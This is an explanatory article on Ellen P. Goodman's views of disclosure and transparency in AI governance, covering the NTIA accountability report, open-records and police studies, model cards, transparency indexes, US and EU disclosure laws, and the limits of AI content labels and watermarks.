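# Ellen P. Goodman on disclosure and transparency as tools for governing AI systems

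## Why does Goodman think accountability depends on disclosure?

In AI governance, disclosure is information that the organisations behind an AI system give to regulators, researchers, customers or the public. It may describe the system's training data, its test results or the uses it is unsuitable for. Sometimes it is only a notice that a company is using AI. Disclosure is meant to create transparency, which means that people outside the organisation can see what the system is and what it does.

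Ellen P. Goodman is a professor at Rutgers Law School in the United States who specialises in information and media law. She was studying what such openness can achieve well before the current generation of chatbots. For about 18 months, until the end of March 2024, she was senior adviser for algorithmic justice at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises on policy but cannot regulate. There she was the principal author of a report on how to hold the makers and users of AI systems to account.

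Goodman brought the project to the NTIA herself. In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024), a podcast interview from the month after she left the agency, she recalled watching the European Union, Britain and some American states develop rules that relied on audits and assessments of AI. She concluded that such rules would need far more infrastructure before they could hold anyone to account. The NTIA asked the public 34 questions in April 2023, received more than 1,440 comments, and published its report in March 2024. The report gives the agency's position, while Goodman stressed in the interview that the views she expressed there were her own.

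### Accountability as consequences

Goodman has heard people who work on technology policy use "accountability" to mean transparency, responsibility, or explainability, which is the ability to give reasons for what a model did. She uses the word more narrowly, and told the Technology Policy Institute that accountability "only occurs when there are consequences for choices". In another podcast interview, the Center for AI Policy's *Ellen P. Goodman on AI Accountability Policy*, she named the usual sources of those consequences: markets that reward or punish a seller, regulators who set rules in advance, and courts that impose liability after the fact.

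A company can be fully transparent about a bad product, publishing every failed test, and still go on selling it. A lender can explain exactly why its software turned somebody down, and nobody may act even if the reason is unlawful. A firm can call itself responsible when no one is in a position to disagree. None of these cases counts as accountability in Goodman's sense, because nobody has faced consequences for a harm or changed course to avoid them.

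Consequences depend on disclosure because whoever imposes them needs information first. A buyer cannot favour the safer of two systems when neither seller reveals how its system performs, and a regulator cannot enforce a rule against conduct it cannot detect. Goodman (2024) set out this dependence in the accountability chain she described for the NTIA in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*.

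The chain starts with information, which comes from documentation, disclosure and access. Documentation is the records an organisation keeps about how it designed, trained, tested and changed a system, whether or not it publishes them. Disclosure gives information to people outside the organisation, and access lets them examine or test the system themselves. All of this supports evaluations, such as audits, which check a system against stated claims or criteria, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Evaluations can then lead to consequences through liability, regulation and market pressure. The NTIA calls the information and evaluations together "accountability inputs". Without documentation, an auditor may not know what the system was meant to do, and a court may have little to rely on except the company's word if it has no evaluation of the system.

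Goodman treats disclosure as a first step that is close to necessary for accountability but not enough without audits and penalties. "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," she wrote for the NTIA. She gave the example of a policy that promotes disclosure of training data, performance limits and model characteristics for high-risk systems. The effects of such a policy depend on the liability rules, whether a relevant regulation exists, and whether customers can use the information when they decide what to buy.

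Accountability does not always depend on disclosure, because some harms are plain to see. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car knows what happened, can find out whose car it was, and can sue without the help of a disclosure rule, though they may need disclosure to prove why the car failed. The argument for disclosure is strongest when the victim sees nothing unusual. This is often the case with AI in ordinary use, since software that scores, ranks and filters people generally does so out of their sight.

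### Who owes information to whom

In a footnote, the NTIA quotes a definition by Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who treat accountability as a relation between two parties. One must justify its conduct to the other, called the forum, which asks questions and passes judgment. On this view, accountability requires information, because the forum must know something about the conduct to question it. The definition leaves open who the forum is. Tom Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute asked Goodman roughly that question, and her short answer was anyone an AI system affects.

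Goodman's general rule is that everyone in an AI system's supply chain should answer for the harm they impose on the next party. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. Many of these systems pass from one business to another, so the developer has to answer to the deployer that buys from it, and the deployer has to answer to its users. Accountability is also owed to people who never use the system but are affected by its results, such as job applicants whose applications it sorts. Regulators told the NTIA that it is owed to them as well, because they want to apply the statutes they already have.

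A company can be both a developer and a deployer if, for example, it takes a model that somebody else trained, trains it further on its own records, and uses the result on its own customers. The NTIA deals with this overlap by grouping developers and deployers together as "AI actors". It accepts that others, including end users, can also cause harm, but regards developers and deployers as the most relevant targets for its policies.

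Information also gets lost when data and models change hands. Goodman said that developers often obtain datasets from third parties without fully understanding what is in them, then sell their models without necessarily knowing where the buyers will use them. An employer may not know what data trained its new screening tool, and the developer may not know how the employer configured it. Goodman considers this "more evolution than revolution", though she thinks it makes AI more opaque than earlier technologies. Because deployers may not have the relevant facts, a duty to disclose that falls only on them will miss a good deal.

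Businesses need information about AI systems too, as do victims and officials. Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that ordinary businesses want to weigh the risks of an AI system before they adopt it, but often cannot find out enough to do so. Disclosure is close to a commercial convenience for them, since they can at least turn down the deal, which a job applicant usually cannot do.

### The rejected job applicant

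Goodman illustrates the argument with an example from hiring. American employment discrimination law applies to employers who use AI as it does to any other employer. In theory, then, an applicant rejected by a biased system has a right and a remedy.

A rejected job applicant sees the same short email whether a manager or a piece of software made the decision, and someone who does not know that an AI system played a part has no reason to ask about it. An applicant who does find out must then show that the system discriminated, and a single rejection is very weak evidence of that. More useful evidence would include how the system scored the other applicants, which groups it passed over and how often, and what data it learned from. The employer and the developer have that information or could produce it, but the applicant and the applicant's lawyer do not have it.

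American courts already let a plaintiff demand documents from the other side, but generally only after a lawsuit has begun, and a plaintiff needs some factual basis to begin one. Somebody who has never heard of the screening system will not have that basis, so a special disclosure rule is still necessary.

Goodman says the applicant needs to know that the employer used the system, and the applicant's lawyer or advocate needs access to some of the data. Neither gives the applicant a new right, but the existing right is very hard to use without them. This is why she told the Technology Policy Institute that the NTIA project viewed existing laws and law enforcers as the "clients or customers" of accountability inputs. Enforcement agencies have a similar problem. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can act against deception under the same legal standard whether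 or not AI was involved, but it may struggle to detect a violation if the system is opaque. Four federal enforcement bodies, including the Commission, had declared in April 2023 that they would apply existing law to discrimination by automated systems, but they still had to find the cases.

Goodman offers this as an illustration. She gives no count of applicants who lost a good claim because they lacked data, and the nature of the problem would make such a count hard to produce. Better evidence comes from her earlier work, in which she and a colleague requested the information.

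### Asking governments for their records

Disclosure should be easy to get from public agencies. Open-records laws already require them to hand over documents when citizens ask, with some exceptions, and an elected government owes the public an account of its decisions in a way that a private firm does not. Goodman and Robert Brauneis, also a law professor, tested those laws by filing 42 open-records requests in 23 states for essential information about six programs that state and local governments were using to make predictions. They reported the results in 2018 in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*.

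They picked the most widely used and best-reviewed programs they could find, including some made by for-profit companies, nonprofits, and partnerships between academics and private firms. This was sensible, because a poor result from obscure or shoddy products would have been easy to dismiss.

They looked at local government because its decisions can affect people very directly, and because its agencies are short of staff and money, which makes them the most likely to hand the analysis to a private vendor. The vendor may then make policy choices that neither the agency nor the public ever sees. Suppose a state buys software to predict which prisoners will reoffend if paroled. Somebody has to decide what counts as reoffending (any arrest, or only a conviction for a violent crime?), how many years ahead to look, and how many harmless people the state will keep in prison to avoid one bad release.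 If the vendor's engineers settle these political questions while building the product, no official has to defend the answers, and officials may not even know that the choices were made.

Brauneis and Goodman sought documents to find out whether a citizen could use open-records law to discover the policy judgments inside an algorithm and evaluate how useful and fair it was. In almost every case, they found that a citizen could not.

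Brauneis and Goodman concluded that trade secrets, properly understood, are not the biggest obstacle to transparency, though they are usually blamed when an agency keeps quiet about a product its vendor calls confidential. Meaningful transparency will not usually require the code that runs a predictive model, which is the part a vendor has the best claim to protect. Brauneis and Goodman did find trade-secret claims that went much too far, and they count these as a real problem.

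In the parole example, the code would show how the program turns a prisoner's age and number of past arrests into a score. It would probably not show why the state chose to predict arrests instead of convictions, what data the vendor considered and left out, or whether people with high scores reoffended more often. Those answers belong in other documents, such as a statement of the agency's goals, an account of how the vendor developed the model, and a study of how accurate the predictions were. An agency could publish much of this without letting a competitor copy the product.

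Often the more basic problem is that the agency has no records to disclose. Open-records law gives people a right only to records that exist. If an agency never wrote down its objectives for an algorithm or checked whether the algorithm met them, it has nothing to release about either, even if it answers a request honestly and completely. The agency may also be unable to disclose how a vendor built the model, because the contract didn't require the vendor to share that information.

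Brauneis and Goodman propose remedies for these gaps. They argue that governments should record what they want an algorithm to do, how they put it into practice and how they tested its predictions against what actually happened. Contractors should tell the agency enough about how they developed the algorithm. Agencies and courts should accept trade secrecy only as the limited exception that the law allows. The article also lists eight types of information that an agency's records should contain. Much of this depends on what an agency demands before it signs a contract, because a vendor has no reason to agree once it has the contract.

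The study covered six prominent programs rather than a random sample, so it can't show what share of all government algorithms are opaque. It also dates from 2018, before governments could buy chatbots. Still, it challenges the view that a legal right to information is enough, because two law professors who knew how to use that right mostly failed to get what they needed. The study also shifts the emphasis of Goodman's argument from disclosure towards documentation, since a duty to release records achieves little unless somebody also has a duty to write them.

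### The British police and a voluntary standard

Governments can also publish information without waiting for anyone to ask, though they vary widely in how much they publish. New York City's directory of algorithmic tools gives little beyond names, usage data and short descriptions of each tool's purpose and how it works, while Canada has required the release of the source code of AI that the government owns. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which began as a voluntary scheme in November 2021, a public body fills in a template about each tool, with a short plain-language part and a longer technical one, and the government puts the result online.

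While officials were trying out the UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard, Goodman joined a group of researchers in Britain to ask what the police thought of it. In February and March 2022, the team interviewed 16 people, ten from police organisations and six from commercial firms and consultancies that work with them. *The UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (Oswald, Chambers and colleagues, 2022) reported the original findings, and *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023) followed as a conference paper.

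Most interviewees saw some good in the standard. British policing rests on the idea that officers draw their authority from public consent, and several interviewees thought that openness about algorithms would help earn that consent. Police forces could also learn from one another's tools and mistakes. The researchers found no overriding reason to keep the standard out of policing.

The worries were mostly practical. Interviewees could not tell which tools the standard covered or how much detail it wanted, and they expected the paperwork to take up staff time. Some feared that the public would misread the numbers. An accuracy rate of 60 per cent "doesn't sound very good at all", one police interviewee said, and readers would not know how current methods compare. Another thought disclosure might worry people without telling them enough to reassure them. A commercial interviewee thought that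 criminals might exploit a tool that predicts which crimes the police can solve, because it relies on so few pieces of evidence that a careful offender could avoid leaving them. The same person doubted that anybody could do this with a domestic abuse tool. This interviewee was also unsympathetic to complaints about paperwork, since forces should be answering the template's questions anyway.

Trade secrecy came up here too, and it seems harder to overcome than in the American study. One commercial interviewee told Zilka and colleagues that once a supplier publishes its algorithm, nothing stops someone else from taking and selling it. Another said that their own firm shares all of its software with the police, but that rivals whose code is their main selling point probably would not. Oswald and colleagues recommended that police purchasing contracts require suppliers to disclose what a tool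 does, what data goes into it and how well it performs. For sensitive tools, they suggested a version of the record that only an independent oversight body would see. Brauneis and Goodman had reached similar recommendations in a different way four years earlier.

The study interviewed only sixteen volunteers, and people who agree to an interview about transparency may well like it more than their colleagues do. The researchers acknowledge this and note that their interviewees may not reflect the views of chief officers. They also spoke only to people who might write the records or supply the tools, not to people who might want to read the records.

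In September 2024, someone made a freedom of information request for every police submission under the standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) listed two, from three of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales. One described a domestic abuse risk tool from the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces, and the other an analysis of sexual convictions by West Midlands Police. Both tools had been part of the government's 2022 pilots, so in about two years the police had submitted nothing beyond the trial entries. The department noted that the police are operationally independent and that the standard was not mandatory for them. It added that every chief constable had signed a covenant on the use of AI that adopts many of the standard's features.

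## What should AI developers disclose, to whom and in what form?

The British standard at least sets the same questions for every public body. When the NTIA began its inquiry, private AI developers had no common form, and each decided what to publish about its models. Much of the agency's report is about what they should publish.

The report makes recommendations to the rest of the federal government. Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute that work on it began before ChatGPT came out, and that the NTIA consulted widely before settling on its questions for the public. An NTIA employee read every comment. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations, though Goodman remembered the second figure as 250. Industry wrote nearly half of the organisations' comments, advocacy groups 37 per cent, and universities and other research bodies most of the rest. Companies that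 might have to disclose more were therefore well represented. Commenters broadly agreed that the public needs more information about AI systems, but disagreed about the details.

### Keeping records

Goodman's report for the NTIA describes two ways for information to leave a company. Developers and deployers "push" it out when they publish a document or send one to a regulator. Outsiders "pull" it when they get access to a system and examine it themselves. The NTIA wants both, and wants companies to update their disclosures as they change their systems.

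Disclosure depends on records, which Brauneis and Goodman had found missing in local government. Commenters told the NTIA that developers should document the problem a system is meant to solve, where the training data came from and how they selected it, how they built and tested the model, what risks they found and what they did about them, and where the system performs badly. One commenter proposed that the documentation should, at a minimum, be detailed enough to retrain the model from scratch. Another wanted deployers to record what they put into use, what they had changed since development and what went wrong. Goodman, speaking for herself, added effects on workers to the list because many commenters had raised job losses without being asked.

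The NTIA agreed with commenters that these records should be kept for as long as a system is in development or use, plus some years, but it did not specify how many. The law firm DLA Piper had suggested three years after a system's retirement, and a group of music organisations at least seven. The longer period would help a copyright owner who discovers late that a model was trained on their work.

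### Datasheets, cards and labels

Developers already have several formats for making such records readable to outsiders. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection process and recommended uses. An employer considering a screening tool could use a datasheet to check whether the people in the training data resemble its applicants.

A model card describes a single model. The usual outline, from a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, covers basic facts about the model, its training and test data, ethical cautions, the uses the developer intends, and the unintended uses it can foresee. Developers should break down performance figures by affected group and by setting, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

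A system card covers a whole product, which may combine several models with ordinary software. It can trace one input through every step to show how the system produces a ranking or a prediction. OpenAI told the NTIA that this wider view is usually the important one, because a system's effects also depend on usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

The AI "nutrition label", modeled on the panel on American food packaging, is the shortest format. According to FedScoop's *NTIA calls for independent audits of AI systems in new accountability report*, its entries include the product's name, the type of model, the base model, how long the company keeps data and whether a human is involved. The label would help a buyer compare two products, but an engineer would not learn much from it.

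### Why the cards are hard to compare

Google, Meta and OpenAI all cited the Mitchell paper in documenting their models, but Goodman and the NTIA staff compared several documents from the period and found that they differed.

Meta's model card for LLaMA, a language model it released in early 2023, gave the percentage of training data from each source, including 67 per cent from CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages, and 4.5 per cent from the code-sharing site GitHub. A few months later, Meta's card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from Meta's own products. Google's card for PaLM 2 discussed intended uses and known limitations but gave little detail about training data, and Google had published no card for Bard, the chatbot built on PaLM 2. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware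 and computing power behind it, and how it had built the dataset. By contrast, the BigScience research project documented its BLOOMZ model with a short model card, a detailed dataset card listing specific sources, and a paper on the training method.

A buyer who wants to know which of two models was trained on more computer code needs a figure for each. The first LLaMA card gives one, but it doesn't help the buyer compare LLaMA with a model whose developer never gave a figure. Even Meta's own two models cannot be compared on this point.

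Readers also can't tell why a card leaves something out. Google may have omitted details of PaLM 2's data because it considered them secret, because it thought nobody would want them, or because it had no good records. The reason matters because a regulator can demand only records that exist, as with the local governments' algorithms. OpenAI's report was less informative than some of the others, but it said that the company was withholding the details. A standard form would help if it required an answer in every field, even if that answer was "we did not measure this" or "we will not publish this".

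The NTIA accepts that some of these differences may exist because the systems themselves differ. It still concludes that disclosure at a company's discretion is less useful than standard, regular disclosure, and most commenters who addressed the point agreed. Some commenters doubted that current cards were working at all. Researchers at Berkeley wrote that long model cards and system cards were important but "not serving the needs of users or affected people".

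### Different readers

The NTIA proposes several versions of a disclosure, with different levels of detail, because a job applicant, a machine-learning researcher and a national security official need different information. The government would get confidential reports on sensitive matters such as very large training runs. Experts and regulators would get technical detail, and the general public would get plain language or a short label. People affected by a system should also know when someone is using it. New York City already requires this of employers that use AI in hiring or promotion.

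The agency also suggests that some readers may need intermediaries to interpret disclosures. Free Systems recently took on this role with *Model Cards*, which turns the documents that AI companies publish into trading cards so that readers can compare models and notice gaps in the reporting.

Answering some questions requires access to an AI system rather than documents about it. A researcher who suspects a lending system of discrimination may need only its input data and its decisions, which is called black-box access. Other researchers will need to run their own inputs through the system, or to examine the model's components, its training data and the company's internal decisions. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studied dangerous capabilities in AI models, asked for the most access, arguing that an evaluator should have everything a thief would have after stealing the model,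 because otherwise the test will underestimate what the thief could do.

The NTIA identifies three main risks in giving outsiders this access:

- Researchers may face legal claims for breaking a website's terms of service or infringing copyright. Several commenters proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people doing genuine research into AI risks.
- Companies may lose trade secrets or expose the controls that prevent misuse. They can reduce this risk by giving access through a controlled software interface, with more access for more trusted researchers.
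- People whose personal data is in the system may lose their privacy. A study of bias in lending, for example, may need records about loan applicants. Researchers can collect less data, obscure the sensitive parts before storing them, and use techniques that allow analysis without revealing individual records.

The agency also wants someone to vet researchers and monitor what they do with sensitive components, but it does not settle who would do the vetting. If the company vets them, it could turn away researchers it dislikes.

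### Registers and incident databases

Cards describe a system in general, but not where organisations are using it or what has gone wrong. The NTIA suggests national registers of high-risk uses and of audits whose results can be disclosed, along with a database of incidents. It wants the database to include events that caused no harm, for much the same reason that aviation authorities study near misses. It also warns that a register could point attackers to weak systems.

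An incident database depends on reports, and companies have little reason to volunteer their failures. The NTIA expected that filling one would take either incentives or a legal duty, along with an easy way for ordinary people to report. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts a record 362 publicly reported incidents for 2025. That figure probably reflects growth in use and press attention as well as any change in how safe the systems are, and it excludes failures that nobody noticed or reported.

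### What the report would require

The NTIA's recommendations on disclosure are softer than its general position. It wrote that policy should not "lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that the government should require some measures, depending on risk.

The NTIA put standard disclosures, including cards, datasheets and labels, under "guidance". It said agencies should work with companies and others to improve them, and thought this could advance without legislation. A strengthened federal government "could" take on the registers. The NTIA wanted the government to support and fund researcher access, but wrote that the government could also favour suppliers that allow such access.

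The NTIA report's firmest recommendations on requirements are that agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed", and that the government should require its suppliers, contractors and grant recipients to adopt sound practices for governing AI. Either requirement could indirectly make disclosure compulsory. An agency that orders an evaluation may also have to order the documentation that the evaluator needs, and the NTIA acknowledged that some agencies would need new powers to do so. But the report does not recommend that every developer publish a model card, or name any fact about a model that every developer must disclose.

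Even this went too far for Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. She told FedScoop that policymakers should rely on voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster, and that businesses should hire AI engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers.

### After the change of administration

The NTIA had described the recommendations in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) as a natural follow-on to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had wanted Congress to fund, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The report never had legal force, so nobody had to repeal it, and its summary page is still on the NTIA's website. Congress has not turned the report's proposals for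 standard disclosures into law.

American developers therefore remained largely free to choose what to publish, which makes the following year a reasonable test of Omaar's position. The best evidence comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly survey by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about foundation models, large models that can serve many purposes. The questions cover how a company built its main model, what the model is like and how people use it.

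The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the drop comes from changes to the scoring. The researchers kept only nine of their 100 questions unchanged and made several of the others harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague list of what its model could do, but now it must name the specific abilities it trained the model to have. Some of the drop also reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

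The drop in participation is easier to interpret. For the 2024 edition, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached filled in a standard report, and on average each revealed new information on more than 16 questions. This supports the NTIA's view that a common form draws out information. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers asked agreed to take part, which suggests that companies will not keep filling in a form merely because academics ask.

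Training data remains the weakest area. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points on the basic properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned none for basic information about the model. Many of them publish model cards or technical reports, but Wan and colleagues conclude that these documents generally lack essential facts. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of risk when they released the model. None disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score is due to the model having already seen the answers.

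Downloadable models are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (August 2026) examined sixteen prominent open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI calls for. BLOOMZ was more of an exception than the start of a trend.

### Trade secrets, security and lawsuits

Companies have reasons to limit what they disclose. The International Center for Law & Economics told the NTIA that revealing data sources can expose a firm's know-how and discourage investment. DLA Piper warned that more transparent models are easier for bad actors to manipulate.

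The 2025 index provides some evidence on both points. IBM scored 95 and earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, including the data, computing power and cost, so commercial secrecy does not make such disclosure impossible. But IBM put the model's total cost at about $10 million, and the companies thought to use the most computing power, which may have more to lose, were the least open about it. Business customers also seem to make a difference, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers take on some of a model's risks and therefore ask more questions, which fits Goodman's view that markets can reward disclosure when customers can use it.

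Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. A cautious company can evidently publish a general description of its safeguards, though this does not show that publishing the details of every weakness would be safe. The NTIA's proposed tiers of disclosure are a sensible answer to much of the security objection, provided that the confidential version reaches someone who can judge it.

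Fear of litigation is harder to deal with. Copyright owners have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. A company facing such claims has a strong reason to say little about its sources. On Goodman's account of accountability, that fear is a poor justification for secrecy, because the information is valuable precisely when it helps an injured party bring a claim. The fear is also a good reason to doubt that voluntary disclosure of training data will improve by itself.

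### What the law now requires

The European Union has gone furthest on training data. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, using an official template, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators to request, and give businesses that build on a model the information they need to understand it. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from these last two duties. The Act divides disclosure among the public, customers and regulators much as the NTIA's tiers do, but the public gets the least. The Act's code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation.

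California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing one, a developer must publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to a state office. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow, which partly addresses the problem of unexplained gaps. They must also keep the full version for five years.

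New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, and gave its Department of Financial Services the power to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Frontier developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, and the largest companies will have the heaviest duties.

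Both state laws focus on catastrophic risk, and neither requires developers to disclose their training data. A separate California statute, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires a high-level summary of the data used to train generative AI. These laws do little to help the rejected job applicant. The company that makes a screening tool is unlikely to have trained a frontier model, and a summary of catastrophic risks would not show which applicants the tool passed over.

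The federal government may also oppose the state laws. On 11 December 2025, eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

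## What can labels on AI-generated content achieve?

A content label describes something an AI system produced, while model cards and datasheets describe the system itself. The label is a notice to viewers about where a picture, recording or text came from, usually just that AI made it. Goodman doubts that labels help ordinary viewers much, though politicians often treat them as a complete solution to deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people or events. She sees more value in the information behind the labels, if it reaches people who know how to use it.

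### Four meanings of provenance

The usual name for that information is provenance. Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that people use the word in several ways. Copyright owners mean the origin of training data, because they want to know whether a model learned from their work, and if so, whether it was with consent, payment and credit. People worried about deepfakes mean a flag that content is synthetic. A news organisation may want proof that it really issued a video carrying its name, which is called authentication. Provenance can also mean a history of edits, showing for example that somebody merged two images or altered another person's footage.

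A law that serves one of these purposes may do nothing for the others. For example, a novelist can't learn from a flag on synthetic images whether a model was trained on her books. Goodman thinks authentication is probably more robust than flagging, though it covers far less content. That seems right, since anyone passing off a fake has a reason to remove the flag, while people have a reason to sign their work if they want to be believed.

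### How signatures and watermarks get lost

The leading standard for authentication comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or editing program attaches a record to the file, listing who made it, the tools they used and the edits they made, and signs the record cryptographically. If someone without the signing key later alters the picture or the record, the two no longer match and software can detect the change.

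The record accompanies the picture but is not part of it, so a screenshot copies only the picture, and a platform that doesn't support the standard may discard the record. Goodman points out that a video may pass through an editing tool and two or three platforms, all of which have to recognise the record for it to survive. A picture without a record looks normal, so a missing record doesn't prove anything about where the picture came from.

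A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, slightly changes an image's pixels in ways that software can detect but people can't see, and the mark survives filters and ordinary compression. According to Goodman's report for the NTIA, someone may still find a way to remove the mark, and the program that checks for it usually has to share a secret with the program that embeds it. That secret is hard to keep if anyone can download the model.

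### Why a watermark gives a probability

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to work through the choice of words. The NTIA report cites a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, a random-looking rule based on the preceding words divides its vocabulary into favoured and disfavoured words. The model then gives the favoured words a small boost, so it chooses them more often when several words would fit. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can work out which words it favoured at each point and count them. (In practice the units are tokens, which may be parts of words.)

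Suppose the rule favours half of all words, and a checker finds 140 favoured words in a text of 200. A writer who knew nothing of the rule would use about 100 by luck. The standard deviation, which measures how far luck typically moves that count, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. The score is therefore

(140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7

or 5.7 standard deviations above chance. Text without the watermark would score that high about once in 130 million tries, so the checker can be confident.

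Editing makes a watermark harder to detect. If someone rewrites half the text, the 100 surviving words might include 70 favoured ones and the 100 new words about 50. The total of 120 gives a score of 2.8, which about one in 350 texts without the watermark would reach by chance. That may be enough to raise suspicion about one essay, but a platform that checked a million human-written posts against that threshold would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of them.

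Even these odds are somewhat optimistic. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) compared this kind of score with real error rates and found more false positives than the theory predicts. Developers can strengthen the watermark by boosting the favoured words more, but this makes the writing worse. A low score doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because it may have come from a model with no watermark.

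### The case against relying on labels

A group of about 20 specialists who met in Washington in December 2024 to discuss synthetic media saw some value in labels but thought policymakers should not rely on them alone. Goodman's institute at Rutgers and the publication Tech Policy Press convened the group, which included computer scientists, free-speech lawyers and people from the Associated Press and Nvidia. Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025) reported the results in *Synthetic Media Policy*, warning that they did not reflect the precise views of every participant.

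An "AI-generated" label does not show whether content is accurate. An infographic made with AI may present accurate data, while a photograph may mislead people about a real event through cropping alone. A viewer who treats the label as a warning will doubt the accurate infographic and trust the misleading photograph.

Labels may also make unlabelled content seem more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. In 2025, most of the evidence came from the fact-checking warnings that Facebook began attaching to false stories in 2016, rather than from AI labels. Those warnings had only modest effects on the spread of disinformation.

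Labels do little to address the harm of sexual deepfakes. One participant noted that the people who make these deepfakes often label them as fake and share them on sites devoted to AI-generated material. The images humiliate the person they depict even if no viewer believes they are real.

### What later studies found

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on AI labels themselves. It reports an online survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 social media posts that paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

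Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, which they did 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. But people in the two groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a weak sign that it was true. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

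This supports two of the roundtable's worries fairly directly. But it comes from a survey that asked people to judge each claim, and people scrolling through a feed may pay less attention to both the claim and the label.

Explaining the labels may not help much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which the implied truth effect from credibility warnings persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. The paper also describes an experiment in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling them that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing, which is what social media feeds contain.

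Labeling may also hurt honest creators. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people trusted others less when those others disclosed using AI. Creators who keep quiet avoid this loss of trust as long as nobody finds out, which weakens any scheme that relies on people to label their own work.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate and less interesting, but did not significantly change people's support for the policy it discussed or their general concern about misinformation. This suggests that labels may not destroy trust in everything online, but may not stop AI-generated content from persuading people either.

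All of this depends on platforms applying the labels. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for AI and for sensitive subjects, and had experts examine 500 of them. The deepfakes the experts identified had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of them. The researchers also uploaded content from ten popular AI tools. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of the files that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly stripped the signals out afterwards. If viewers do treat a missing label as a good sign, this patchy coverage helps the unlabelled deepfakes.

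### The case for public labels

A gain of about three percentage points is small, but it could affect many people. If a deepfake had 160,000 viewers and the gain held across all of them, about 4,500 fewer people would believe it. Experts are unlikely to reach those viewers while they are looking at the post.

People also want to know whether content is AI-generated. Participants in the focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey thought labels would help them identify AI images and avoid deception, though they were wary of how platforms would apply the labels. People may want to know for reasons unrelated to whether a claim is true. For example, someone admiring a landscape photograph may care whether a photographer was there.

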